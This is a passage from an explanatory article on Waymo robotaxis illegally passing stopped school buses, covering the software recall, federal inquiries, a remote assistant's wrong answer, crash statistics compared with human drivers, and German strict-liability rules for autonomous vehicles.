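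Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated the affected cars so that they would no longer prioritize keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted more incidents and told NHTSA that five occurred in November after the update. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were boarding and leaving buses. A district official said Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

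One of the later incidents had a different cause, human error. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Referring an unclear case to a person is a reasonable fallback, and the car sent the right question. But it had already stopped, which was the safe action, and the wrong answer led it to drive on. A more cautious design would keep the car stopped when its sensors and the assistant disagree.

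By late January, Austin had documented 23 illegal passes and Atlanta nine, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation.

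### Are human drivers any better?

Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January, four of them before the Waymo car did. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the city's human drivers committed more than 10,000 violations a year before a recent decline, and that his company's cars do better around school buses than people do. CBS News reported his statement in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The totals cannot show that Waymo's cars do better, because the company runs a small fraction of Austin's cars. Testing his claim would require comparing violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

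The figures on injuries are much stronger. Waymo compared its record over about 127 million driverless miles in four cities with what average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 81% fewer injury crashes overall. The pedestrian figure corresponds to 48 fewer crashes, which implies about four instead of the predicted 52. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 80% to 98%, which is large even at the low end.

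The company compiled these numbers itself, and the result depends on how well it matched its cars' driving with human driving on the same kinds of road. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo employees also took part, compared liability claims and also found that Waymo's cars did better than human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, the cars had two claims for bodily injury, while human drivers would have had about 26.

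Deaths are too rare to compare confidently over this distance. NHTSA estimates that there were about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2024. Under the rule for error-free tests, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. The national average also includes driving on motorways and country roads, which differs from driving a taxi in a city.

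Neither comparison gives a separate figure for children or covers animals. A self-driving car could be far safer than a human driver for pedestrians in general and still drive too fast outside schools, since children near schools make up a small part of the total. Cars running the same software also share its faults, whereas when one human driver passes a school bus, the driver behind may not. One software release gave more than 3,000 cars the same fault within weeks. A correct update can remove a fault just as quickly, which no campaign aimed at human drivers has done.

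### Who is liable

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, a vehicle's keeper must compensate anyone the vehicle injures while in operation, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The keeper is whoever runs the vehicle at their own expense and controls its use, so for a robotaxi this would normally be the operating company. The main exception is for events entirely outside the ordinary risks of traffic, such as natural disasters. For injuries and deaths caused by an autonomous car, the Act caps this strict liability at €10 million per accident, twice the usual limit. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, which may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective. Strict liability closes the responsibility gap, at least for compensation, because victims do not have to show who could have predicted the car's decision.

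German law also allows for a child's limited ability to look after herself. A court can reduce an adult's compensation if he carelessly walked into the road. It generally cannot do so for a child under ten who runs into moving traffic, so a nine-year-old in the Santa Monica girl's position would keep her full claim.

A cat has no legal claim of its own. Under Germany's Civil Code, animals are not things, but the rules about things apply to them for most purposes. KitKat's owner could have claimed for his loss. If the cat had survived, he could have claimed for vet's bills well above what a shop cat would sell for.
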